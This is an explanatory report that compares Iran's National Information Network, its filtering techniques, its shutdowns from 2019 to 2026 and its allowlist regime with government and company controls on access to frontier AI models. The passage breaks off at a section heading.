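# Iran's National Information Network as a precedent for licensed national gateways to frontier AI models

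## What it means to gate access to a network or an AI model

Iran's National Information Network (NIN) is a state-run network that keeps domestic services working when the authorities restrict or cut connections abroad. Nearly all traffic between Iranian residents and the rest of the world crosses state-controlled gateways, and in 2026 the government moved from blocking particular foreign sites towards admitting only approved users and services. Companies and governments now also restrict who may use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, by country, nationality, corporate ownership or approved list. Iran has restricted access for longer and across a whole population, so its experience may show how such gates work, whom they stop and what losses they cause.

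Access to a network and access to AI models were both cut off abruptly in 2026. On 8 January, during nationwide protests, internet traffic from Iran fell by nearly 90% in half an hour and to effectively zero by about 18:45 UTC, according to traffic records from the network company Cloudflare in *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026). On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US company Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer, including Americans. Mythos 5 came back on 30 June for a small pre-approved group and Fable 5 the next day, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

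In January the operators of a network stopped carrying traffic, whereas in June the network carried all traffic as usual but a company stopped answering one kind of request.

### The vocabulary of access control

A gateway is a point that all traffic or requests must cross, where an operator can inspect, admit or refuse them. Iran's main gateway belongs to the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) explains that domestic internet providers depend on TIC for their links abroad, so TIC can cut off many separately run networks at nearly the same moment without any action by the providers. A smaller gateway, run by a research institute known as IPM, mainly serves universities. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) notes that it has still been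 subject to state censorship despite its separate connection. The domestic network behind these gateways is the National Information Network (NIN). Officials present it as a project for better connections, local content and digital sovereignty, while human rights organisations call it an infrastructure for surveillance and censorship. The EUI Global Governance Programme credits it with expanding some domestic infrastructure but concludes that its design puts state control first.

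A gateway operator needs a rule for deciding what passes. Under a blocklist, the operator admits everything except what is listed, while under an allowlist (also called a "whitelist") the operator admits only what is listed. Two lists of the same names can have very different effects, because the default determines what happens to anything nobody has considered. A new foreign website is open to users under a blocklist until a censor notices it, but blocked under an allowlist until somebody applies for it and gets approval. ASL19's *From Blackout to Whitelist* (2026) describes Iran's change of method in these terms. Filter.Watch (2026), which monitors Iranian internet policy, reports a plan to make the domestic network the default in law and the international internet a conditional exception.

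An allowlist of people requires a way to identify them. According to ASL19, the Iranian government tracks citizens' identities and devices through the SHAHKAR and HAMTA databases. Companies use know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks developed to combat money laundering, to verify a customer's identity before or during service. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes extending KYC to cloud computing, with providers logging each verified customer's use and refusing large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified.

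A geofence is a cruder filter, with which a provider refuses service based on where a user appears to be. The user may be far from that location, because an internet address shows only where the connection comes out. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on running AI models, instead uses the word for keeping computation inside a chosen jurisdiction. Anthropic, for instance, lets customers choose whether a model runs only in the United States or anywhere. According to the taxonomy, such settings are meant for cooperative customers and regulators. They help a German hospital follow its data rules, but would do little to stop someone determined to get in.

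An export licence is a government's permission to supply a controlled item to a foreign recipient or for a stated use. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues most licences for commercial technology. The controlled items in AI used to be chips and, for a time, the files that make up a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites legal commentators who observed that the June directive was the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model.

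### Why a hosted model can go dark and a downloaded one cannot

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. To get an answer, someone has to load the file onto suitable hardware and run the calculation. For most frontier models, the provider does this. The user's software sends a request over the internet through an API, the interface to the model on the provider's machines, along with a key that identifies the account. For each request, the provider's system checks the account, runs the model and sends back the text.

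Under this arrangement, each exchange requires fresh permission. The provider can block an account or a country, or shut off an entire model, by changing the check, and the customer then keeps its old answers but cannot produce new ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that governments relying on such services can lose the model at any moment through an administrative order, without notice and usually without any contractual remedy.

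An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with enough hardware can copy the model and run it without sending requests to the developer for approval. The developer can take down the download page, sue over the licence terms or stop releasing new versions, but cannot disable copies that other people already have. TRT World's *No longer a fable, not a myth either* adds that holders can remove safety measures and retrain the model for other purposes, which is why US policymakers long treated weights as the sensitive item and paid much less attention to API access.

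On the evening of 8 January, a subscriber in Tehran to a model hosted abroad lost access to it, along with foreign email and everything else hosted outside the country. But somebody with an open-weight model on a laptop could have kept using it as long as they had power.

Downloading a model does not make its user fully independent. The larger open-weight models need expensive server hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can cut off their access. A downloaded model also stays as it was on the day of the download. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that countries which regard Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against American pressure depend on China continuing to release them. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* relayed a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies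 to discuss a ban on foreign access, possibly covering models not yet released.

### Four places to put the gate

Someone can refuse a person access to a frontier model at several points, which differ in who controls them and how much the controller can see.

A state can gate access at the user's national network, as Iran does through its state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). The network operator can cut off everyone in the country quickly, and the foreign provider has no say. The operator can usually tell which service a user is contacting, but if the connection is encrypted, it cannot read the question or the answer. It therefore tends to block or allow whole websites, types of connection or classes of subscriber. It also cannot control the use of a model running on a machine inside the country, unless the state acts against the machine itself.

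An AI provider can gate access through its account system, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so. The provider can see a user's account, payment method, apparent location and the text of their requests, which is far more than a network operator sees. But it often doesn't know the fact a government wants to sort people by, such as nationality. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign nationals and which were US citizens, and Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that this turned an order about foreigners into a blanket ban. Afterwards, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

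An intermediary can also gate access. Many businesses have no account with the developer and instead use Claude or an OpenAI model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which runs the model in its own data centres and bills the customer itself. The cloud company can cut off the customer, and the developer can cut off the cloud company. Reseller proxies are unauthorised intermediaries. They buy access where the provider permits it and pass it on to users where it does not. In China, people call them "transfer stations". The provider sees one paying account and may not know how many people use it. If it closes that account, they all lose access until the reseller opens another.

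**The hardware.** Every model, hosted or downloaded, needs chips, and the most advanced ones come from few suppliers. Governments that control the export of these chips can restrict access to them through licences. In November 2026 the United States extended this control from the shipment of chips to their remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a requirement for suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.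 Licensing works slowly, because officials can refuse a shipment or prohibit a use but cannot turn off a chip already installed abroad. However, it is the only one of these gates that affects open-weight models, because a company can do little with a published file unless it has the machines to run it.

### Facing inward and facing outward

Iran's controls face inward, limiting what its own residents can reach. The foreign services beyond the gateway have mostly done nothing to cause this, and many would welcome Iranian users. Most controls on AI models face outward, with a company or its home state limiting what outsiders can reach.

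An "outsider" can be someone living inside the country. The June directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees in San Francisco, as well as those abroad.

The direction of a control changes who wants to defeat it and who will help them. Aceto and colleagues recount that when Iran cut international traffic by about 90% in June 2025, groups working for internet freedom abroad helped millions of Iranians keep some connection. A user shut out by a frontier AI company has no such ally at the company, which imposed the restriction, but the user's own government may be content to see it fail. The direction also affects how users can challenge a restriction. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the tiers of access to frontier models, on what published criteria, and what recourse is open to people denied access. Foreign customers have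 especially weak recourse because they are not constituents of the government that made the decision.

Few countries use only one type of gate. Russia's digital ministry has drafted inward-facing rules that would require foreign AI models to keep their Russian users' data on Russian territory for three years, and the authorities could ban those that did not, CoinGeek reports. China, which has long filtered what its residents can reach abroad, is now considering the outward-facing ban described above. One person can also face both types. An Iranian who wants to use ChatGPT has to get past TIC and then past OpenAI, which serves only the countries on its list.

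### An analogy without an acknowledged model

No government is known to run a licensed national gateway for frontier models, meaning a state-authorised operator that everyone in the country must go through to reach a foreign model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), written in September 2024, contains the nearest published proposal. It sketches a partnership between the United States, allied governments and companies to train frontier models together. The weights could then go to licensed entities in each participating country, which would offer API access there. Such an entity would be a national point of supply like TIC, but it would hold the model itself, whereas TIC only controls the connection to services that others run.

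In early June 2026 Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days because of the directive, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to three diplomatic sources in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. That would be an allowlist kept on the supplier's side. It would be looser than a national gateway, because nothing in the reported discussions would oblige a partner country to send its users through a single operator.

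No author is known to have brought Iran's National Information Network (NIN) into the debate over access to AI models. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions Iran, but his comparison is with the Strait of Hormuz. He says the United States has shown that it controls a chokepoint it can open or close at will. The Substack writer okhodjaev, discussing access lists and Central Asia, makes a comparison with large banks that drop correspondent accounts in whole regions to get rid of a risk. An article in Tech Policy Press discusses the NIN in a related debate about digital sovereignty, and treats it as a reason to put people's ability to stay connected ahead of sovereignty. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a digital security organisation, writes about the internet in general in *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*. He warns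 that other authoritarian governments could copy Iran's approach more cheaply than China's, because Iran has added restrictions to infrastructure it already had.

The comparison is therefore an analogy, and nobody designing controls on AI is known to have taken Iran as a model. It is closest where restricting foreign access to a model would require a system for controlling individual users inside the receiving country. For example, a supplier state might let a country use a frontier model on condition that a licensed local operator checked every user. The operator would have to know who its customers were and be able to refuse them individually. The local government could then order the operator to refuse people for the government's own reasons.

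## How Iran's gateways work, and how they were used from 2019 to 2025

Iran's control of foreign traffic started with a list of forbidden web pages. New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* describes how, in the mid-2000s, officials began censoring blogs with the methods they already used on books and newspapers. They listed forbidden words, topics and names, and anyone who requested a page that mentioned one saw a notice instead. From 2008, a committee under the judiciary decided which pages to block. Later notices also recommended permitted sites. For instance, readers who tried to visit the blocked site of the Iranian Journalists' Association saw a recommendation for the "Muslim Journalists' Association", its officially recognised substitute.

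Blocking a list of pages was of little use to the government in a crisis. During the protests after the presidential election of June 2009, it blocked Twitter and Facebook and slowed connections for weeks, but slow connections hamper banks and offices as much as protesters.

Work on a separate domestic network began soon afterwards. In *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, Madory (2026) recounts mapping an early version in 2012 with the researcher Collin Anderson, using servers inside the country. Iranian networks were passing traffic to one another using addresses that begin with 10, a range that internet standards reserve for private use, such as inside an office. A bank's server with such an address can serve customers all over Iran but cannot be reached from abroad. Iran officially launched the network in August 2016, according to a Mehr News Agency report that Sadeghi Jahromi and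 Jaskolka cite.

A 2017 requirements specification and a 2020 master plan define the National Information Network (NIN) as infrastructure that can meet all of Iran's needs for connections, services and content without the internet. The link to the internet is optional, and operators can restrict it or switch it off while the national network keeps running. The specification set targets for March 2026. *How Iran's National Information Network Works* (2026), which reviews both documents, concludes that Iran has missed many of the targets for development and quality but has largely met those for monitoring, control and running without foreign links.

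### Who gives the order and who carries it out

The Supreme Council of Cyberspace adopted both documents. Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, created it in the early 2010s alongside the communications ministry. This put the direction of internet policy under his oversight. The president chairs the council, but New Lines Magazine notes that elected governments have lacked both the numbers and the influence to control it.

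The Supreme National Security Council, the highest security body, gives the order to cut the country off. It also answers to the supreme leader. According to *How Iran's National Information Network Works*, this council assesses the threat. Its subordinate bodies and joint committees of the two councils then set a level of access for a city, a province, a type of network or the whole country. TIC, which operates the main gateway and belongs to the communications ministry, applies the decision at the border. Mobile operators, internet providers and data centres apply some of the restrictions inside the country.

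This account matches boxes in the planning documents' diagram to real institutions, and official statements do little to confirm the match. *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), a report by Miaan Group, ASL19 and the outage monitor IODA, records that the communications ministry attributed the restrictions it announced on 13 June 2025 only to "the competent authorities". It also cites reports that by 2022 provincial security councils and the interior ministry could request temporary cuts. The elected government has some say too. During the long shutdown of 2026, amid growing protests against the restrictions, President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a new headquarters under his first vice-president, and its first act was to restore internet access to its pre-war state.

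IPM, the academic gateway, gave Iran its first internet connection in the 1990s, years before TIC entered the business. TIC now handles the vast majority of foreign traffic, according to Madory. Having two gateways lets the authorities treat universities differently from everyone else. On 9 January 2026, the day after the country lost internet access, universities regained service through IPM for several hours.

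Some Iranian companies run part of their services outside both gateways. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced the routes to networks that still seemed active during the 2026 shutdown. They found that about 98% of the routes to ArvanCloud, an Iranian cloud company, ended at its machines abroad and never crossed TIC. SabaIdea, which owns the video site Aparat, had 5 of its 15 address blocks on a foreign content delivery network, and TIC could not block those five without disrupting that network's other customers. This kept some Iranian content visible from abroad, but it is little evidence of whether subscribers in Iran could reach the internet outside the country.

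### The official case and the critics' case

Officials give two security reasons for the network. The first is that foreigners might cut Iran off from the internet. In a letter after the 2019 shutdown, Khamenei told President Hassan Rouhani to "immunize the country against internet cutoffs from abroad". The worry has some basis, since OpenAI and other foreign companies refuse Iranian customers. The second is the risk of attack. In June 2025 a government spokesperson justified the shutdown by citing disrupted banks, a hacked cryptocurrency exchange and enemy drones that the spokesperson said were controlled over the internet. Ehsan Chitsaz, the deputy communications minister, publicly disputed the claim about drones, because a drone that Iran had brought down used its own satellite link.

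The third official argument is that domestic traffic should be cheaper to carry, because a page stored in Tehran uses none of the international capacity that Iran has to buy from foreign carriers. But Freedom House's *Iran* reports that the government has also worked to make foreign access more cumbersome and expensive, while pressing people to keep to the domestic version of the internet. If subscribers pay less for domestic traffic, the difference may therefore reflect government policy as much as the cost of carrying it.

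Critics of Iran's internet shutdowns focus on the killings that took place during them. ARTICLE 19's *Iran* (2020) states that the government cut off more than 80 million people in November 2019 and that the authorities killed hundreds as the shutdown continued. *How Iran's National Information Network Works* argues that every full shutdown except the one in June 2025 coincided with killings in the streets, and concludes that the shutdowns' main purpose is to keep the outside world from seeing what happens. The timing fits that purpose, but it would fit an effort to stop protesters from organising equally well.

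Miaan Group raises a different objection, that the network weakens a deterrent to censorship. Opponents of censorship have long relied on "collateral freedom", which means putting forbidden material on large cloud platforms that local businesses also need, so that a government cannot block the material without hurting its own economy. Once banks, shops and ministries run on a domestic network, the government has much less to lose by blocking those platforms. The official case for the network rests on the same property, because a network that would keep the banks open if foreigners cut Iran off will also keep them open when Iran cuts itself off.

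### One request from a phone in Tehran

When someone in Tehran types hrw.org, the address of Human Rights Watch, into a phone, the request first reaches the mobile operator, whose equipment the planning documents call the access network. The operator can stop the request by turning off mobile data, for one district or for every customer.

If data is on, the request joins other users' traffic in an aggregation network and reaches a layer of regional data centres. A request for an Iranian shop might go no further, because the shop's machines are in that layer or connect to it. A request for hrw.org continues to the core network, which TIC runs, and then to the border gateway. The design also includes filtering points inside the access and core networks, so the operators can block a request well before it reaches the border.

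Opening a web page takes several messages, and the filter can block the page at any of them. *IRBlock* (Tai, Sengottuvelavan and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of filtering.

To open hrw.org, a phone needs the site's numerical address. It sends a query, usually unencrypted, to a server of the domain name system (DNS), which works like a directory. If the query is for a forbidden name, the Iranian filter discards it and sends back a forged answer, an address beginning 10.10.34, which leads to a block page inside Iran. China's filter also sends a forged answer, but it lets the real query and answer through.

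Some phones get the true address by another method, then connect to the site and request the page. On older, unencrypted sites (HTTP), this request includes the site's name in plain text. When the filter finds a forbidden name there, it replies with a page that reads "403 Forbidden".

Most sites now use encryption (HTTPS), which hides the page and everything the user types. But one machine may host many sites, so the phone has to send the name of the site before encryption begins. The filter reads that name and, if it is on the blocklist, forges a reset, a signal that makes a device close the connection. Engineers call this kind of reading deep packet inspection (DPI).

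The fourth kind, protocol filtering, blocks traffic by type. QUIC, a newer way of carrying web pages, encrypts even the opening message. A filter can decrypt that message, but this takes a lot of computing power, and dropping all QUIC traffic takes much less. QUIC sends its data using a method called UDP. Many VPNs, which carry traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad, also use UDP, and the filter drops much of the other UDP traffic too. It sends no notice when it drops traffic, so the phone is left waiting for a reply.

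TIC can also drop all traffic at the border, whatever its domain name or type. To a phone user, this looks much like a slow website.

### What the measurements found

These filters are hard to study from inside Iran because volunteers risk punishment, and US sanctions and Iranian rules make it difficult to rent a server there. Tai and colleagues were able to study them from North America because the filters treat traffic entering Iran the same way as traffic leaving it. When a message from abroad contains a forbidden name, the filters send a forged reply, even if no machine exists at the Iranian address.

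From November 2024 to 15 January 2025, researchers sent test messages every day to all of the roughly 11 million internet addresses allocated to Iran. Messages to about 6.8 million of them drew forged DNS answers and block pages. Dropped traffic produces no reply, so the researchers tested for it indirectly. They sent a packet that resembled the start of a QUIC connection, then a DNS question about a forbidden name along the same path. If no forged answer came back, the filter had already begun discarding that path's traffic. They found this at about 5.4 million addresses. They did not test encrypted sites at this scale, because they would have had to send forbidden names to other people's working servers.

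They also tested more than 700 million site names and found over 6 million blocked, which belonged to 3.3 million registered domains. About half of those domains, 1.7 million, were blocked by rules against every site with a particular ending. The blocked endings included .porn, Israel's .il and .com.mx, which Mexican businesses use. Blocking whole endings makes a blocklist take little work to maintain, but it also shuts out many sites that no official has looked at.

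The scan found less than 1% of the addresses of the mobile operators MCCI, Irancell and RighTel behind the DNS and HTTP filters, compared with more than 98% at TCI, the largest Iranian network in the scan (and a different company from TIC). Tai and colleagues suggest that certain networks may have exemptions or looser rules, but it is more likely that the mobile operators filter their customers at a point that test messages from abroad never reach. The three operators hold about 4 million of the 4.2 million addresses that showed no filtering, and it is hard to believe that most Iranian phones were uncensored. New Lines Magazine describes Iranians losing WhatsApp and Instagram after the 2022 protests, with no exception for phones.

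Individual addresses provide better evidence of exemption. The address that hosts the president's website triggered no filtering, and neither did two belonging to the foreign ministry, although their immediate neighbours did. Security researchers had earlier linked both ministry addresses to a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, so Tai and colleagues leave open whether the exemption was deliberate or accidental, or whether it was why the hackers chose those addresses. The filter also forges an answer for google.com, but the forged answer contains a genuine Google address. Lange, Niere and colleagues (2025), in *I(ra)nconsistencies*, found the same for several domains.

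It is less clear who built the equipment. Global Voices' *Iran’s digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) focuses on Protei, a company with roots in St Petersburg and an office in Jordan. Protei's documentation describes DPI software that can block or slow particular services, operate on a schedule and allow only approved sites. The Jordanian firm lists Irancell as a client. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, examined leaked Iranian emails and found that Protei had been selected to supply core components, including DPI, for the mobile operator Ariantel. This evidence links Protei to two Iranian operators, but not to the filters at TIC's border gateway. Global Voices acknowledges that Protei's exact role is unclear. It may have supplied hardware, training or something else.

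### Three shutdowns

Between 2019 and 2025 Iran restricted foreign access nationwide three times, and each time by a different method. IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* and Miaan Group give the outline:

| | November 2019 | September–October 2022 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | Protests over fuel prices | Protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody | War with Israel |
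| Length | About six days | About 100 hours, spread over two weeks | 18–21 June, within some 12 days of disruption |
| Connections | Mobile and fixed-line | Mobile only | Mobile and fixed-line |
| Domestic services | Patchy | Largely working | Working |

In 2019 the authorities had to disconnect providers one at a time. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver to. If a provider withdraws its announcements, traffic from abroad no longer has a route to its customers. OONI's *Report on Iran's internet blackout* (2019) shows that mobile operators were disconnected first, on 16 November. The other providers followed over several hours, and according to Miaan Group, full isolation took more than a day. Foreign traffic fell to about 5% of normal.

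Withdrawn routes, to which Miaan Group attributes this shutdown, seem to explain only part of it. The routing records that Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka examined show that on 17 November, a day into the shutdown, other networks could still see routes to about 85% of Iran's address blocks, the same share as before it. The share fell to 62.3% by 20 November and 54.7% on 21 November, by which time the providers had withdrawn routes to about 440 blocks. For the first days, then, somebody must have been discarding traffic on routes that still existed. Madory also describes both methods, though he says the shutdown lasted almost two weeks, perhaps because service returned slowly after 21 November.

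The shutdown hurt the domestic economy badly. According to Internet Society's *Iran (Islamic Republic of)*, the chief executive of Takhfifan, an Iranian shopping website, told a newspaper that the company had lost 80% of its sales and would have to close if the connection did not return. Domestic services were supposed to carry on, but *How Iran's National Information Network Works* includes a first-hand recollection from Iran that they worked only sporadically. Khamenei's letter to Rouhani two weeks later gave the communications ministry two months to produce a plan for expanding the network's basic services, with particular attention to a search engine, a messaging platform, data centres and a national operating system.

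In September 2022 the authorities chose a narrower shutdown. From 21 September to 3 October, Irancell, MCI and RighTel lost their foreign connections on most days from about four in the afternoon until midnight, and further cuts followed on three days in October. Fixed lines stayed up, though with heavier filtering. Protesters in the street depend on mobile phones, whereas offices mostly use fixed lines during the day, so the state could disrupt the protests for about a third of the hours in those two weeks and leave much of business alone. Madory and Peter Micek of the digital rights group Access Now called this an internet curfew and warned that limiting the collateral damage of shutdowns would make them more likely. Anyone with a working fixed line could still get news and video out.

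The June 2025 shutdown affected everybody again, but this time TIC enforced it at the border and left nearly all routes in place. Disruptions began on 13 June, a few hours after Israel's first air strikes, and worsened on 17 June. On 18 June traffic fell to roughly a tenth of its normal level. It began to recover on 21 June and was back to normal by 25 June. Internet Society's *Limited Internet in Iran* gives the length of the whole episode as 11 days and 22 hours.

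*Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports censorship tests that happened to be running from a rented server inside Iran when the shutdown began. The server repeatedly requested 9,000 popular sites from the researchers' machine in Germany, which showed how the filter treated each name. In early June, the filter blocked about 15% of the sites, whether the request used DNS, HTTP or HTTPS, and did not block QUIC. In the days after 13 June, it blocked all QUIC traffic and 97% of DNS queries sent over TCP, which DNS uses less often than UDP. It blocked only slightly more ordinary web requests than before. At some point between 13:10 and 14:00 UTC on 18 June, the server became unreachable, and it remained so for a week.

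Anonymous and colleagues interpret the earlier blocking as preparation, and suggest that continuous testing could give warning of a future shutdown. Their results come from a single server, and one case is not enough to tell how often such blocking would be a false alarm. In *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear*, Cui's team, working from outside the country, supports their main point and also found that the shutdown spread in phases from some networks and services to others.

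Miaan Group describes several layers of control at the border during the blackout. Only DNS, HTTP and HTTPS could pass, so most VPNs and file-sharing programs failed. Forged DNS answers and connection resets then blocked forbidden sites on the protocols that remained. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) reports the same three protocols from tests inside the country, and found the interference at the same point on the network path for every provider tested. The paper does not state how many providers were tested, so it adds only modest support to Miaan Group's account.

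The new method cut traffic within hours, without any provider's cooperation, while the 2019 shutdown took more than a day. Miaan Group overstates the speed in calling the control "instant". Cloudflare's records show traffic falling sharply around midday UTC on 18 June and not disappearing until about 20:00. Recovery was less uniform. TCI and one other network came back first, the big mobile operators later, and the researchers' server not until 25 June.

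Miaan Group infers that the shutdown also caused less disruption at home, because the domestic network stayed up throughout and carried banking, government services and online shopping. It does not measure the difference, and its report describes considerable harm. People fleeing the bombing got lost without Google Maps. The authorities blocked the text messages that foreign services use to confirm a login, which locked many people out of WhatsApp, Signal and Gmail, and the domestic apps could not cope with the users who moved to them. Still, each improvement in domestic services since 2019 had reduced the disruption caused by cutting off foreign ones. A government deciding whether to block foreign AI models would face a similar tradeoff, which would depend heavily on the quality of its domestic models.

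The greatest gain from leaving routes in place was more precise control over who could connect. It provided little secrecy, because the government had announced the restrictions itself and Cloudflare, Kentik and IODA all recorded the collapse. Miaan Group called the episode a "stealth blackout" because monitors that track only routes detected little change. Madory describes the advantage in precision when writing about the shutdown of January 2026. When a country withdraws its routes, as Egypt did in 2011, nobody there can connect. If the routes remain and the gateway discards traffic, its operator can make exceptions.

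The authorities were already making exceptions in June 2025. From 18 June they also blocked traffic into Iran, then began approving particular Iranian websites for visitors from abroad, according to Filter.Watch. They approved some news sites at once, while others waited for review. The software-sharing site GitHub remained open to users inside Iran, who used it to share reports on what still worked. Some people kept their foreign access throughout because their SIM cards were on a separate approved list.

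## Iran's allowlist of 2026: who was let through and on what terms

The approved SIM cards that kept some Iranians online in June 2025 caused a scandal that November. X, which Iran blocks, began showing where its users were based, revealing that some Iranian officials and journalists were connecting directly from Iran with "white" SIM cards, mobile lines exempt from filtering. According to Middle East Eye, the exposed accounts included those of Fars and Tasnim, news agencies close to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Some officials and journalists then changed their displayed location to "West Asia".

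Abbas Abdi, a reformist columnist who has long opposed filtering, had already admitted having such access and defended it. According to Iran International, he argued that the cards spared journalists a punishment nobody should suffer, but said he would condemn the exemption if journalists had promised something in return. President Pezeshkian vowed in early December to turn the white lines "black". On 11 December his office announced that a ban was under way for everyone, according to The New Region's *Iran begins ban on ‘white SIM cards’ for all users, officials included* (2025). By March his government was publicly defending privileged access.

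### The cut of 8 January

Protests began on 28 December, and at first the authorities disrupted service district by district. Filterwatch, a monitoring project of Miaan Group, collected reports that phones in Tehran's Grand Bazaar and university areas appeared connected but could load nothing. On 8 January, at 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing the routes for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. IPv6 carries less than 1% of the data entering Iran, according to Madory, so few people would have noticed. Filterwatch believes the aim was to push traffic onto IPv4, the older system, which Iran's inspection equipment handles better. IPv4 traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had almost stopped by 18:45.

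IODA found that about 98% of Iran's IPv4 routes were still visible to other networks, but responses to its probes, short messages sent to check whether a device replies, fell to about 3%. So, as in June 2025, somebody was discarding traffic on routes that still existed.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka provide evidence of where the traffic disappeared, which these two figures do not show. They counted the Iranian machines visible from abroad on 7 January and again on 16 January. The number fell by 98.7% in state telecom networks, 95.5% in commercial networks and 94.4% in mobile networks. Separate organisations run these networks, so the similar losses suggest a single point of control at TIC's gateway.

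It is also hard to tell from the 3% how many people kept their access. Aceto and colleagues note that it may reflect approved users or a flaw in the measurements. The figure could also be too low. A leaked government plan, described by the fact-checking site Factnameh, recommends suspending ICMP, the protocol such probes use, during a crisis. A phone with a working connection might then not answer the probes. Madory found a clearer sign of approved users from 13 January, when traffic to TIC's own network began rising and falling with the time of day, as human activity does. That network is not normally a major destination, and he thinks approved people or services were connecting through it.

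In the first days the authorities also cut most of the services the domestic network was supposed to protect. Filterwatch reports that they shut down the NIN, text messages, landlines and even the white SIM cards. It also reports that the news agencies Fars and Tasnim kept posting on foreign platforms without interruption, which suggests that some outlets had another connection or staff abroad. A Telegram channel linked to Hassan Khomeini, grandson of the Islamic Republic's founder, resumed posting on 13 January, the day he condemned the protests. Access may have been his reward for the statement, but the timing of one case is weak evidence of that.

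The Supreme National Security Council gave the order to TIC. Filterwatch's *The Network Behind Iran's Internet Shutdown* names Ali Aram, a deputy in the council's secretariat, as the main technical decision-maker and the designer of the allowlist. Irancell's chief executive lost his job during the shutdown. That report says this was because he resisted a total cut, but Filterwatch's other account cites industry insiders who said he had disagreed only about the technical method. His successor, appointed on 18 January, came from a maker of military electronics.

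### Reopening one service at a time

Text messages returned on 15 and 16 January, and domestic platforms on the 17th, initially for accounts that the government had authenticated. Google Search came back on 18 January, while most other foreign services remained unreachable. Wider service returned unsteadily from 23 January. On the 27th, large numbers of Iranian networks began responding to probes again, and traffic was about a quarter of its level before the shutdown. By 12 February it had reached 58.9% of that level, but YouTube had not recovered.

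Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran’s Internet* (2026) lists the foreign services that officials had approved for the general public by late January:

- Google and Bing
- Gmail, Outlook and Google Meet
- Google Maps
- the Apple and Google app stores, and the Apple and Samsung websites
- GitHub and ChatGPT
- PlayStation

Iranians could reach WhatsApp and LinkedIn before the shutdown but now needed circumvention tools to do so. Aceto and colleagues confirm the change for WhatsApp using data from automated tests inside Iran.

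Low traffic and a newly blocked WhatsApp could also result from a much longer blocklist. The return of Google Search on 18 January is stronger evidence of an allowlist, because almost nothing else had come back by then. The leaked plan also suggests an allowlist. According to Factnameh, it calls for engineers to install rules against particular types of traffic, enforce the national system of site addresses, and apply filters by site and network, in that order, before reopening foreign access.

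Newsrooms and selected businesses also regained connections from 16 January, two days before the public got Google Search. Most companies that trade abroad, however, could get permission only through an individual employee or owner who proved their identity.

### Twenty minutes at the Chamber of Commerce

From 15 January, traders could use the foreign internet at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce. The Iranian technology site Zoomit visited, and Filterwatch and the human rights group HANA relay its report. Traders had to come in person, present a business card, register their personal details and a device's internet address, and sign a pledge "not to misuse this privilege". The connection worked only in designated parts of the building. HANA adds that an officer affiliated with the security services was present.

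A gateway can identify an address but not the person using it, so officials registered each address under a verified name. They could then make an exception for one trader and hold that trader responsible for whatever was done on the device. The pledge also carried a threat of consequences for misuse, in wording vague enough that officials could decide later what counted as misuse.

Traders' internet access was poorly suited to running a business. IranWire's *Iran Limits Traders to 20 Minutes of Supervised Internet Access Per Day* (2026) reports a complaint from Majid-Reza Hariri, head of the Iran–China Chamber of Commerce, that merchants got 20 supervised minutes a day, which he said was enough to check a couple of emails. Farshid Shokrkhoda'i of the Iran Chamber of Commerce denied that traders were back online at all. In IntelliNews' *Iranian presidential aide apologises for internet shutdown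 as businesses face continued disruptions*, he said they had to travel to the Tehran chamber or a provincial one and exchange emails through a few shared computers.

A system that requires rooms, supervisors and queues cannot serve many people. But Iran could already do the same check remotely, because the SHAHKAR database links national identity numbers to SIM cards. A mobile operator can therefore grant foreign access to a named person without an office visit.

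### The 88-day shutdown

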